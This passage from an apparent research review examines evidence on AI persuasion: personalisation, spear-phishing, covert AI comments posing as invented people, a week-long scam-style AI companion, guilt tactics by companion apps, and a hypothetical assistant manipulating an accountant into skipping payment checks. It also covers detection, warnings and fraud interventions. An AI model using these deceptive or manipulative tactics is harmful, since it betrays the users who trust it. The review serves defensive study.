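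The clearest benefits therefore come from studies that used psychological traits, and at least some of those measured impressions. The experiments that measured changes in opinion and compared personalisation with a strong generic message or conversation found little or no benefit. This suggests that personalisation adds little to a good argument about a public issue, but no one seems to have tested personality information in an experiment as large and demanding as *Levers*.

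### Donations and vaccinations

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) divided people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Human writers and GPT-4.5 each wrote short social media posts for cancer charities, some of them aimed at a particular group. Participants then read six posts and split a real 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

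In the first study, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts aimed at the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, a personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

Caffier and colleagues reused the AI posts from the first study in the second, so the second study doesn't show that AI had become better at personalising. They replaced the human writers with ordinary Americans, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The gain might have come mainly from the human posts, although the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI in how much personalisation helped. Readers rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its personalised posts 4.93.

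All six posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so extra money for one charity could have come from another charity instead of the reader's own share. The result is therefore better evidence of which appeal people preferred than of whether personalisation can get a reluctant person to give.

*A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* (Brietzke, 2024) is a registered trial at Geisinger, a US health system, that uses medical records to personalize messages encouraging flu vaccination. Medical records reveal more than survey answers, and getting vaccinated is more consequential than giving away a few cents. An algorithm uses what Geisinger knows about each patient to choose among messages tested in an earlier study, 12 of which were still usable. The plan was to enrol at least 90,000 patients, but another record of the trial gives the enrolment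 as 77,482.

The registration describes the trial's design but reports no results. Even a large rise in vaccinations might not be due to personalisation, because a text message can work just by reminding someone to get a flu shot. To find how much personalisation added, researchers would have to compare patients who received the algorithm's choice with patients who received the single best message. The trial also tests only the selection of existing messages. An AI that wrote a new message for each patient might do better or worse.

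### What public posts reveal

A persuader can learn someone's demographics without a survey. Salvi and colleagues note that AI systems can infer personal attributes from Facebook likes, Reddit and Twitter posts, and pictures liked on Flickr. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. It could use small clues, such as a complaint about a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

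That figure covers traits that human readers had also inferred from the comments, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would do with people who reveal less about themselves. Most of these traits are also the kind that added little in the persuasion experiments. Posts may be more useful to a persuader for what they show about someone's current circumstances. If an accountant complains online about a supplier's new billing system, a fraudster knows which company to impersonate and what to write about.

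Phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password, can use details about the target. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI system researched the target online and wrote the email itself, 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails written by human experts had the same click rate, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails.

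The 42-point difference isn't all due to personalisation, because the generic emails were probably also worse written. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than entering a password or approving a payment. Still, the difference is far larger than any in the opinion experiments, plausibly because a phishing email has to look as if it belongs in the target's inbox, whereas a personalised argument about NATO has to be more persuasive than a generic argument that is already good. An accurate detail about the target's work helps get the email opened and makes the lie believable. Neither matters much in the opinion experiments, where researchers paid participants to read an honest message.

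In an unpublished experiment between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. To personalise some of the comments, they first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier public posts. According to the researchers' draft summary, the personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic AI comments about 17%, and ordinary users' comments about 3%.

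The researchers didn't ask users for consent, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, including a rape survivor. After the moderators disclosed the experiment and users protested, the researchers decided not to publish it, so the figures never went through peer review. The comparison with ordinary users is especially weak because no one randomly assigned posts to human and AI commenters. Some people may also have awarded deltas because they believed a false life story rather than because of the argument. The comparison between personalised and generic AI comments is fairer, and it shows a difference of about one percentage point.

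### Learning from the target's responses

A persuader in a live conversation can drop an argument that isn't working and answer the objection the target has just raised. This may partly explain why conversations in the *Levers* experiments changed opinions more than written messages did, but the conversations also took longer and contained more material.

An AI's ability to respond to a person doesn't guarantee that it will be more persuasive than written text. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which parents learned about the HPV vaccine from either a chatbot built on GPT-4o or standard public health materials. Both increased parents' intention to vaccinate by about the same amount. Forty-five days later, parents who had read the standard materials were more likely to intend to have their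 child vaccinated than those who had used the chatbot.

A system can get feedback from a person's body as well as from their text. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and each have four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset secretly or openly sent data to the chatbot on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last exchange. People moved at least one point on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with these signals and 26% of those without.

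That is a big difference, but 24 people is a very small sample, and something other than the signals may have persuaded them. In the conversations with signals, Wei and colleagues also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, with question marks in about 68% of its replies, compared with 92% in the other conversations. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even without the signals.

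Before the main study, the researchers checked whether the instruction alone would change how the chatbot wrote. Judges saw signs of adapting to emotion in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both the signals and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. So the chatbot evidently used the signals. But it could have reacted just as visibly to a misleading signal, and the researchers didn't test whether it had read anyone's emotions correctly. Giving it the same instruction with another person's heart rate would show whether accurate signals matter.

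### Steering choices in simple games

Predicting how someone will respond is harder than noticing how they have just responded. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan built a system that predicted people's responses in simple games. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, either of which might give a reward.

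The researchers first recorded people playing and trained a neural network to predict each choice from the player's earlier choices and rewards. They then had a second system play against this simulated player many times to learn which patterns of reward led to more choices of a target square. The second system then played against new people. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would give a reward, but over 100 rounds it had to assign 25 rewards to each square.

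People chose the target about 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if neither square had an advantage. The system could waste the other square's rewards by assigning them to rounds in which the player would probably choose the target. The player never saw those rewards, so the other square seemed to give fewer rewards than it did.

The researchers also got people to make more mistakes in a game that required them to respond to some images and ignore others. In a third game, people decided how much money to entrust to the system, which then decided how much to return. The researchers could train it either to maximise its own earnings or to make the two players' earnings more equal.

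These experiments show that a system with a good model of how people choose can steer them without any argument. They also came closer to the full-information row of the table than the persuasion experiments did, because the system could predict how a player was likely to respond to each of its moves. But the game made players unusually easy to steer. The system had only a handful of moves, while a persuader can write practically anything. It also had 100 rounds to influence a player who had no reason to prefer either square and lost almost nothing by choosing badly.

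An accountant deciding on a payment has reasons to refuse and may see only one message. They can also check with a colleague or another source that the persuader doesn't control. For the same method to work, the persuader would need a simulated accountant that responded to unfamiliar messages as the real one would. Otherwise it would learn to manipulate the simulation rather than the real accountant.

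### What full information would add

How much full information helps a persuader depends on how much people differ in which approach works on them. Suppose a persuader can choose among five approaches, each of which would work on 20% of targets. If each works on a different fifth of people, a persuader with no information succeeds 20% of the time, while one with full information can choose the right approach for every target and always succeeds. If all five work on the same fifth of people, full information doesn't raise the success rate, and the persuader only learns which targets to leave alone. An experiment measuring the average effect of each approach would give 20% in both cases.

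Political arguments seem closer to the second case. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages tended to sway different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. Responses to lies and pressure may vary more because they depend on a person's circumstances. One accountant might pay an invoice to avoid annoying a manager, while another would pay only if it seemed to come from a longtime supplier. Public posts might reveal the supplier, but the persuader would probably need private messages to learn about the manager.

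Full information would also help the persuader time its messages, because it would know when the accountant was tired or when the colleague who usually checks payments was away. It would know which messages would make the accountant suspicious and could avoid them. Over a hundred contacts in the alarm model, halving the chance of an alarm helped about as much as doubling the chance of success.

No experiment has tested an AI that has full information about its target, and researchers couldn't supply that information. People often don't know what would change their own minds, and researchers can't find out by trying every approach on the same person, because each attempt changes how that person responds to the next.

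Researchers could, however, test the value of private history. They could collect several years of emails and chats from volunteers, then randomly give the persuader each volunteer's own records, another volunteer's records or none. If the persuader did better with the volunteer's own records than with someone else's, the difference would be due to accurate information. But the volunteers would know they were being studied, and ethics rules would again limit the researchers to harmless acts.

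## Repeated contact and how long the effects last

An AI assistant that has worked with an accountant for a year knows some of the accountant's private history, which a stranger would not, and has had a year of conversations in which to use it. Extra time could help a persuader by allowing more exchanges in one conversation, or by letting a relationship develop over days or months. But the effect of a conversation fades once contact ends.

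### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed UK policy with an AI, a debater, a canvasser or a layperson. About two-thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated the same issues again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

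The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points). The researchers argue that people who had only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear would probably show no effect months later.

About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the humans' remaining effect could plausibly be as large as 1.9 points, about a quarter of their original effect. The results better support the conclusion that the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect that it would, because the AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

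The effect on donations seems to have disappeared sooner. Participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. Those who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, down from 14.7 pence. The 1.4 pence difference could easily be due to chance.

The effect of persuasion on opinions probably fades fastest in the first few weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the first *Levers* experiment. If an effect shrank by the same proportion each month and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would have remained after one. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and issues, but the gap is large.

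Some kinds of argument may have longer-lasting effects than others. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a study from the University of Waterloo, most of the opinion changes an AI produced were still there after a week, but after seven weeks only narrative arguments still had an effect. People who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their opinions more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. The arguments that work best in a single conversation tend to be full of facts, so their effects may not last the longest.

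An effect can also shrink because the comparison group changes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which one group talked with an AI that tried to correct a misconception and another talked with a neutral AI. By the two-month follow-up, belief in the misconception had rebounded by 6.0 points in the corrected group and fallen by 9.8 points in the neutral group, although nobody had corrected the neutral group. The fall in the neutral group accounts for about 60% of the apparent fading. That share is uncertain because 20% of the neutral group had dropped out by then, and it could be closer to 40% if those people believed the misconception much more strongly than the analysis assumes.

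### One act or continuing compliance

Whether the effect lasts matters little if the persuader needs only one irreversible act. An accountant persuaded to release a payment during the conversation may regret it a month later, but by then the money is gone.

A plan that depends on continued compliance is much more likely to fail. Suppose the accountant has to approve a false invoice every month for a year and has a 90% chance of doing so each time, independently of the other months. The chance of all twelve approvals is 0.9¹², or about 28%. It would be even lower if the effect of the original conversation faded during the year. An accountant who stops believing the persuader's story may also report the earlier invoices.

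However, an act can give a person new reasons to continue. An accountant who has approved three false invoices may approve a fourth to avoid exposing the others, even after they stop believing the story that persuaded them. The opinion surveys can't measure this effect because their participants had done nothing they needed to hide.

A persuader can also counter fading by talking to the target again. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by 13 points and 40% of any accumulated effect survives each month. With one conversation a month, the effect would eventually alternate between about 22 points just after each conversation and about 9 just before the next. Regular contact would maintain the effect without increasing it indefinitely. This calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated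 conversations sustain or compound the effects.

### Repeated attempts on the same person

Even within one conversation, the effect of extra exchanges is hard to measure. Participants usually decide when to stop, so longer conversations may be more persuasive, or people who are already being persuaded may stay longer. In the debater experiments, the slowed-down AI averaged 6.4 exchanges and the coached debaters averaged 4.7, yet they changed opinions by the same amount. More exchanges evidently don't guarantee a larger effect, although these persuaders differed in other ways.

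There is better evidence about repeated persuasion attempts by an AI. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers. The persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 354 people and a human for another 354. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

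Overall, quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders' success rate stayed steady throughout. In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, became less persuasive at a similar rate to Claude.

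Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Its success on those questions fell by about 1.6 points per question, while any decline on questions where it told the truth was too small to distinguish from chance. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. They went along with Claude 60.5% of the time after an experience of staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

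Part of that difference could arise because sceptical people are more likely to have the experience in the first place. But the same selection should have occurred with human persuaders, where the two figures were almost identical, at 59.1% and 60.0%. Claude's style may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues used a newer Claude model to count repetitive rhetorical features and found many more in the AI persuaders' messages than in the humans'.

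These results are discouraging for a persuader who keeps lying to the same person about things that person knows or can work out. They are less informative about a persuader who builds trust first, because the study required Claude to mislead people about half the time. An accountant's assistant could give sound advice for a year and mislead the accountant once. When Claude argued for the right answer, people agreed with it 88.6% of the time, and an assistant with a long record of being right would presumably start with a similar level of trust.

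### Small requests before large ones

Salespeople and fundraisers often begin with a small request because they expect someone who has agreed once to find the next request harder to refuse. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. A persuader might first ask the accountant to confirm a supplier's address, then to update the supplier's bank details, and then to send a payment.

Evidence on how well this works for an AI is still weak. In the petition experiments, the commitment-escalation strategy, which works this way, did about as well as several others. In the fundraising study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers for escalating their commitments. Like the other ratings in that study, however, this one may mostly reflect how convinced people felt.

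In both cases, the whole sequence also took place within a few minutes. Someone who makes small concessions over several weeks has more time to get used to them, but also more time to notice where they are leading. An experiment could test which effect is stronger by randomly assigning people to receive the small requests on different days, all at once, or not at all before the large request.

### A week of building trust

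Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied a longer relationship, modelled on scams in which criminals spend weeks or months befriending a victim before proposing an investment. The researchers told participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually an AI agent.

The agent mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an invented life story. Its software split long replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, and sent a friendly message if the participant had been silent for a while. Each day the agent received summaries of earlier conversations. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

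After a week, the 22 participants who finished trusted the AI more than the human. They clearly trusted it more emotionally and felt more connected to it, but they did not clearly find it more reliable. They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, a simple apology for being forgetful was enough.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). With so few people, the size of the AI's advantage is very uncertain. The apps were also different, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some participants may simply have had more use for the productivity app.

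The human partners may also have been a weak comparison. They were university employees with six hours of training who took part as a normal work duty. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice, and that those forced to work by criminals have more desperate reasons to succeed.

The more serious problem for judging the effect of time is that nobody received the request on the first day. We therefore can't tell whether a week of friendship made people more willing to install the app, or whether the AI would have persuaded just as many in its first conversation. The study shows that an AI could keep up a false identity for a week without losing the other person's trust, although the researchers had asked participants to keep talking.

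It is harder to keep people in a conversation for weeks when they are free to leave. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published a dataset of conversations in which Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 are in the final dataset. The data could help show whether opinions keep changing from week to week, but mainly among people unusually willing to continue. The researchers also instructed the models to point out fallacies and keep the user on the subject, rather than to persuade the user of a chosen position.

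### Attachment and reliance over a month

Two larger trials followed people for four weeks to see whether they became attached to a chatbot. The chatbot did not try to get anything from them in either trial, so the trials can show whether a relationship develops but not whether someone could exploit it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers made some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal. At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

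Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People's sadness when their conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. This happened even as they felt less understood over time. Much of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the model. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

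A persuader would probably gain most from reliance, which the researchers measured by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI, acted on its advice or used its information. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, and the topic of conversation mattered more. In the first week, people assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters relied on the AI 7.2 points more than people who discussed politics. By the fourth week, the gap was 10.1 points. The gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information also grew, from 4.2 points to 9.3.

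A long relationship of this kind could give a persuader both parts of access. The persuader can reach the target because the target keeps coming back, and can learn things the target would not post publicly. In this trial, though, letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. Longer use may not have caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to use it, and people who are becoming lonely may turn to a chatbot more often. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't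 show how ChatGPT changed people's loneliness overall.

The researchers did randomly assign the type of conversation. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people assigned to discuss personal topics were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who could talk about anything. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that emotional conversations increase reliance, because the trials used different comparison groups, and relying on a chatbot's advice is different from being distressed without it. Emotional dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

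### Delaying a goodbye

Some companion chatbots try to keep their users talking for longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had something else to tell them.

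The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults. The most effective tactic made people up to 14 times as active after saying goodbye as those in the comparison group. This is unusually direct evidence that a chatbot can get people to do something they have just said they don't want to do. The increase is smaller than it sounds, though, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye, so a few more messages can multiply their activity many times.

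People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, so some of the extra messages may have been complaints. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. In the alarm model, a chatbot that uses these tactics is a pushy persuader, which gains a little more time now but increases the risk of losing the target for good. A persuader that wanted a year of contact with the accountant would do better to let them end a conversation when they want to.

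A company that earns money from advertising and subscriptions may still find the exchange worthwhile. De Freitas and colleagues didn't establish whether the companies designed these replies deliberately or the models learned them in training. Either way, the replies push every user to stay.

### Delusions and self-harm after long use

The most alarming reports concern people who developed delusions or harmed themselves after long use of a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of mental health crises and lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving the companion apps Character.ai and Chai, and an earlier study in which chatbots often responded badly when users disclosed a crisis.

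These cases show that serious harm has followed long use, but it is harder to prove that the chatbot caused it. A lawsuit presents one side's allegations. A judge who allows it to go to trial hasn't decided whether they are true, and a settlement usually ends the case before a court decides. A clinician can record that a patient's delusions grew during months of conversation, but can't tell from one patient's history whether that patient would have become ill anyway.

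The month-long trials can't settle the matter either, because finding no average effect on people's mental health doesn't rule out rare and severe harm to vulnerable users. If long use drove one person in ten thousand into a crisis, a trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, yet a service with a hundred million users would have ten thousand of them. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants throughout, which makes serious harm less likely.

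Even if a chatbot contributed to someone's delusion, it may not have steered them towards that belief. De Freitas and colleagues write that chatbots trained on users' preferences tend to flatter people and mirror their beliefs. The chatbot may only have agreed with a suspicion the user already had, as in many of the Claude conversations that Anthropic studied. The same chatbot would have encouraged a different belief in a different user.

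A chatbot steers people if it pushes them towards the same belief or act whatever they bring to the conversation, as the companion apps did when users said goodbye. When a chatbot goes along with a user's despair and the user self-harms, that is a grave failure, but it is weak evidence that anyone could use a chatbot to make a chosen person take a chosen action.

The two could still work together. A persuader might spend weeks agreeing with the accountant about the impatient manager and the badly designed payment system, and only then suggest skipping a check. By then the accountant would be used to the assistant being on their side, and the suggestion would fit their own complaints.

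## Detection, warnings and outside observers

An accountant's AI assistant might agree with their complaints for weeks and then suggest skipping a check on a payment. The accountant may notice the manipulation, or a colleague may notice it first, but this prevents the loss only if the accountant acts differently as a result or someone stops the payment in time.

### Recognising a lie

Most people can't reliably tell from how someone speaks whether they are lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without training or special equipment, whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of true statements but caught 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

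Those judges had almost no information except what they got from the speaker. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students how they had once discovered a lie. Most said they had relied on information from a third party, physical evidence or a confession, often days or months after the lie. An accountant who phones the supplier before paying therefore has a better chance of detecting a fraudulent email than one who studies its wording.

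Lies in conversations with AI seem no easier to spot. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-check rated inaccurate. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

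An inaccurate claim isn't always a lie, and mistakes by the fact-checker would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Participants also had little reason to look anything up. People do better when they already know the answer. The quiz takers, for example, came to distrust Claude after it argued against answers they were sure of. An accountant may know a regular supplier's prices that well, but not a new supplier's.

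### Recognising influence without a lie

When a persuasive AI gives honest advice, the target has no lie to detect. In Anthropic's trial, analysts worked with a secretly directed agent, and 77% reused its arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word. According to Mediafax, only 15% said the arguments came from the AI. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52% said the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

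The analysts may still have known where the arguments came from. People seldom credit software in a report, and TecnoAndroid says it is unclear whether the omission was conscious. An analyst who weighed a sound argument and agreed with it could also fairly call the conclusion their own.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agent influenced analysts who thought the recommendation was mainly theirs about as much as it did those who said the agent had led. With only about 25 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, analysts apparently could not reliably tell whether they had decided for themselves. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports the researchers' view that even experts may find it hard to detect their reliance on AI.

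In the five experiments that gave people deliberately wrong AI suggestions, participants' confidence in their choices nearly doubled while their accuracy fell, according to TecnoAndroid. A company that waits for users to complain will therefore miss many cases.

### Does noticing protect the target?

Suppose the accountant does realise that the assistant is pressing for a payment. Marketing researchers use the term persuasion knowledge for what people know about how others try to influence them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argue that people interpret an action differently once they recognise it as a tactic. A customer then takes a salesperson's compliment as evidence that the salesperson wants to sell the coat, not that it fits. But recognising a tactic doesn't always lead to resistance. The customer may decide that the salesperson is competent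 and buy the coat anyway.

A forewarning tells people that someone will try to persuade them. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn reviewed experiments on forewarning in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) and found that, after hearing a message, warned people generally resisted it more than unwarned people did. But some had already moved towards its position before they heard it, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

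In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned past fraud victims about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher with telemarketing experience phoned them with a mock scam. Warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright, even when the warning had been about a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect weakened over time.

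Inoculation gives people a weakened version of a misleading argument and refutes it in advance. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than untreated people by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person would resist better than about 67% of untreated people, though many inoculated people would still be persuaded. The advantage was 0.22 standard deviations when the comparison group received messages that simply supported what they already believed.

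Some of the benefit may also come from indiscriminate suspicion. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players had become more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. People who become more suspicious in this way reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

### Knowing the source and knowing the aim

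Labeling AI-written messages, a popular proposal, may do little to reduce their persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

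A label of this kind identifies the source of a message but not the source's goal. Readers who think an AI is well informed and has no stake in college sport may even find the label reassuring. The analysts in Anthropic's trial all knew they were working with an AI, but they could not learn from this about the coin flip behind its recommendations.

Even people who know a persuader's aim may not correct for it enough. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Disclosing this made the advisers exaggerate more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. These people knew the advice was biased upward but, unlike the perfectly rational judge in the economists'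 model, had to guess by how much.

### An alarm from outside

An observer may notice things that the target misses. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000) that, when a salesperson's ulterior motive wasn't obvious, people occupied with the conversation were less likely to suspect it than people who were only watching. Thinking of replies leaves less attention for considering what the other person wants.

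In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, FBI agents use social media and public records of cryptocurrency transactions to find people caught in an ongoing investment scam, then call to warn them. According to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*, the US Justice Department says that the operation has notified 10,143 people, 77% of whom hadn't known that the investment was a scam. The department estimates that the operation prevented about $646 million in losses, or roughly $64,000 per person.

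The 10,143 notifications are almost certainly the total since the operation began, although National Law Review and Money Talks News' *Nearly 8 Out of 10 People Warned by the FBI* present them as the total for the year to June 2026. The FBI had already notified 6,475 people by June 2025, according to Orrick's *DOJ releases report on elder fraud and abuse* (2025). Another 10,143 would have brought the total to more than 16,000, but a later announcement reported in Hindustan Times' *US announces 'largest-ever anti-scam' crackdown* puts it at about 11,000. For 2025 alone, KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* gives a figure of 3,780 people notified, 78% of whom were unaware they were being scammed.

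The 77% figure can't be generalised to all fraud victims, because the agents look for people caught up in a current scam, and many of those who see through one have already stopped sending money. The savings are also uncertain, because the FBI has no comparison group of similar victims whom it didn't call. Still, thousands of people failed to recognise a scam in which they had a lot of money at stake, and an outsider could often identify it from the payments without seeing the conversation.

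### Targets who reject the warning

A target may trust the fraudster more than the person who raises the alarm. Julia MacBeth, an FBI supervisory special agent quoted by TribLive, describes the warning calls as "trying to disrupt everything that they believe is true". The target may have considered the fraudster a friend for months before a stranger calls with terrible news. The news can also be dangerous. KTVU reports that in 2025 the FBI referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

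Fraudsters also impersonate the authorities that victims turn to for help. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes cases in which victims told fraudsters they would report them to the FBI, and soon afterwards received a message from a supposed FBI agent with a link for updating the complaint. The FBI now advises that its Internet Crime Complaint Center never makes first contact by phone, email or chat app.

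That advice is sensible, but agents in Operation Level Up do phone people unexpectedly, so a cautious person who has heard it might hang up on a real warning. The safest response is to end the call and then call an FBI office on a number found independently.

Friends and relatives have an advantage here because the target already knows them. According to Money Talks News, the FBI's warning signs include being told to limit contact with relatives or financial advisers. If an AI assistant discouraged the accountant from asking a colleague about a payment, that alone would be a good reason to ask.

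Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, passed in 2025, is meant for people who still won't believe a warning. If the police reasonably believe that someone will send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's transfers for up to 30 days at a time. The order can stop a payment without changing the target's mind. But the law also lets the police overrule adults' decisions about their own money, and the police will sometimes be wrong.

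### Warnings, delays and second approvals

Most fraud warnings come from software, and people often ignore those that don't interrupt them. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 participants. When the browser interrupted people with an active warning, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning, which didn't interrupt them.

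People also learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of its warnings are false alarms. A customer who has dismissed ten warnings about legitimate payments will probably dismiss the next one, even if that payment is fraudulent.

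Browser users behave roughly as this suggests. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings. Chrome users ignored about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of security certificate warnings, which often appear on harmless sites.

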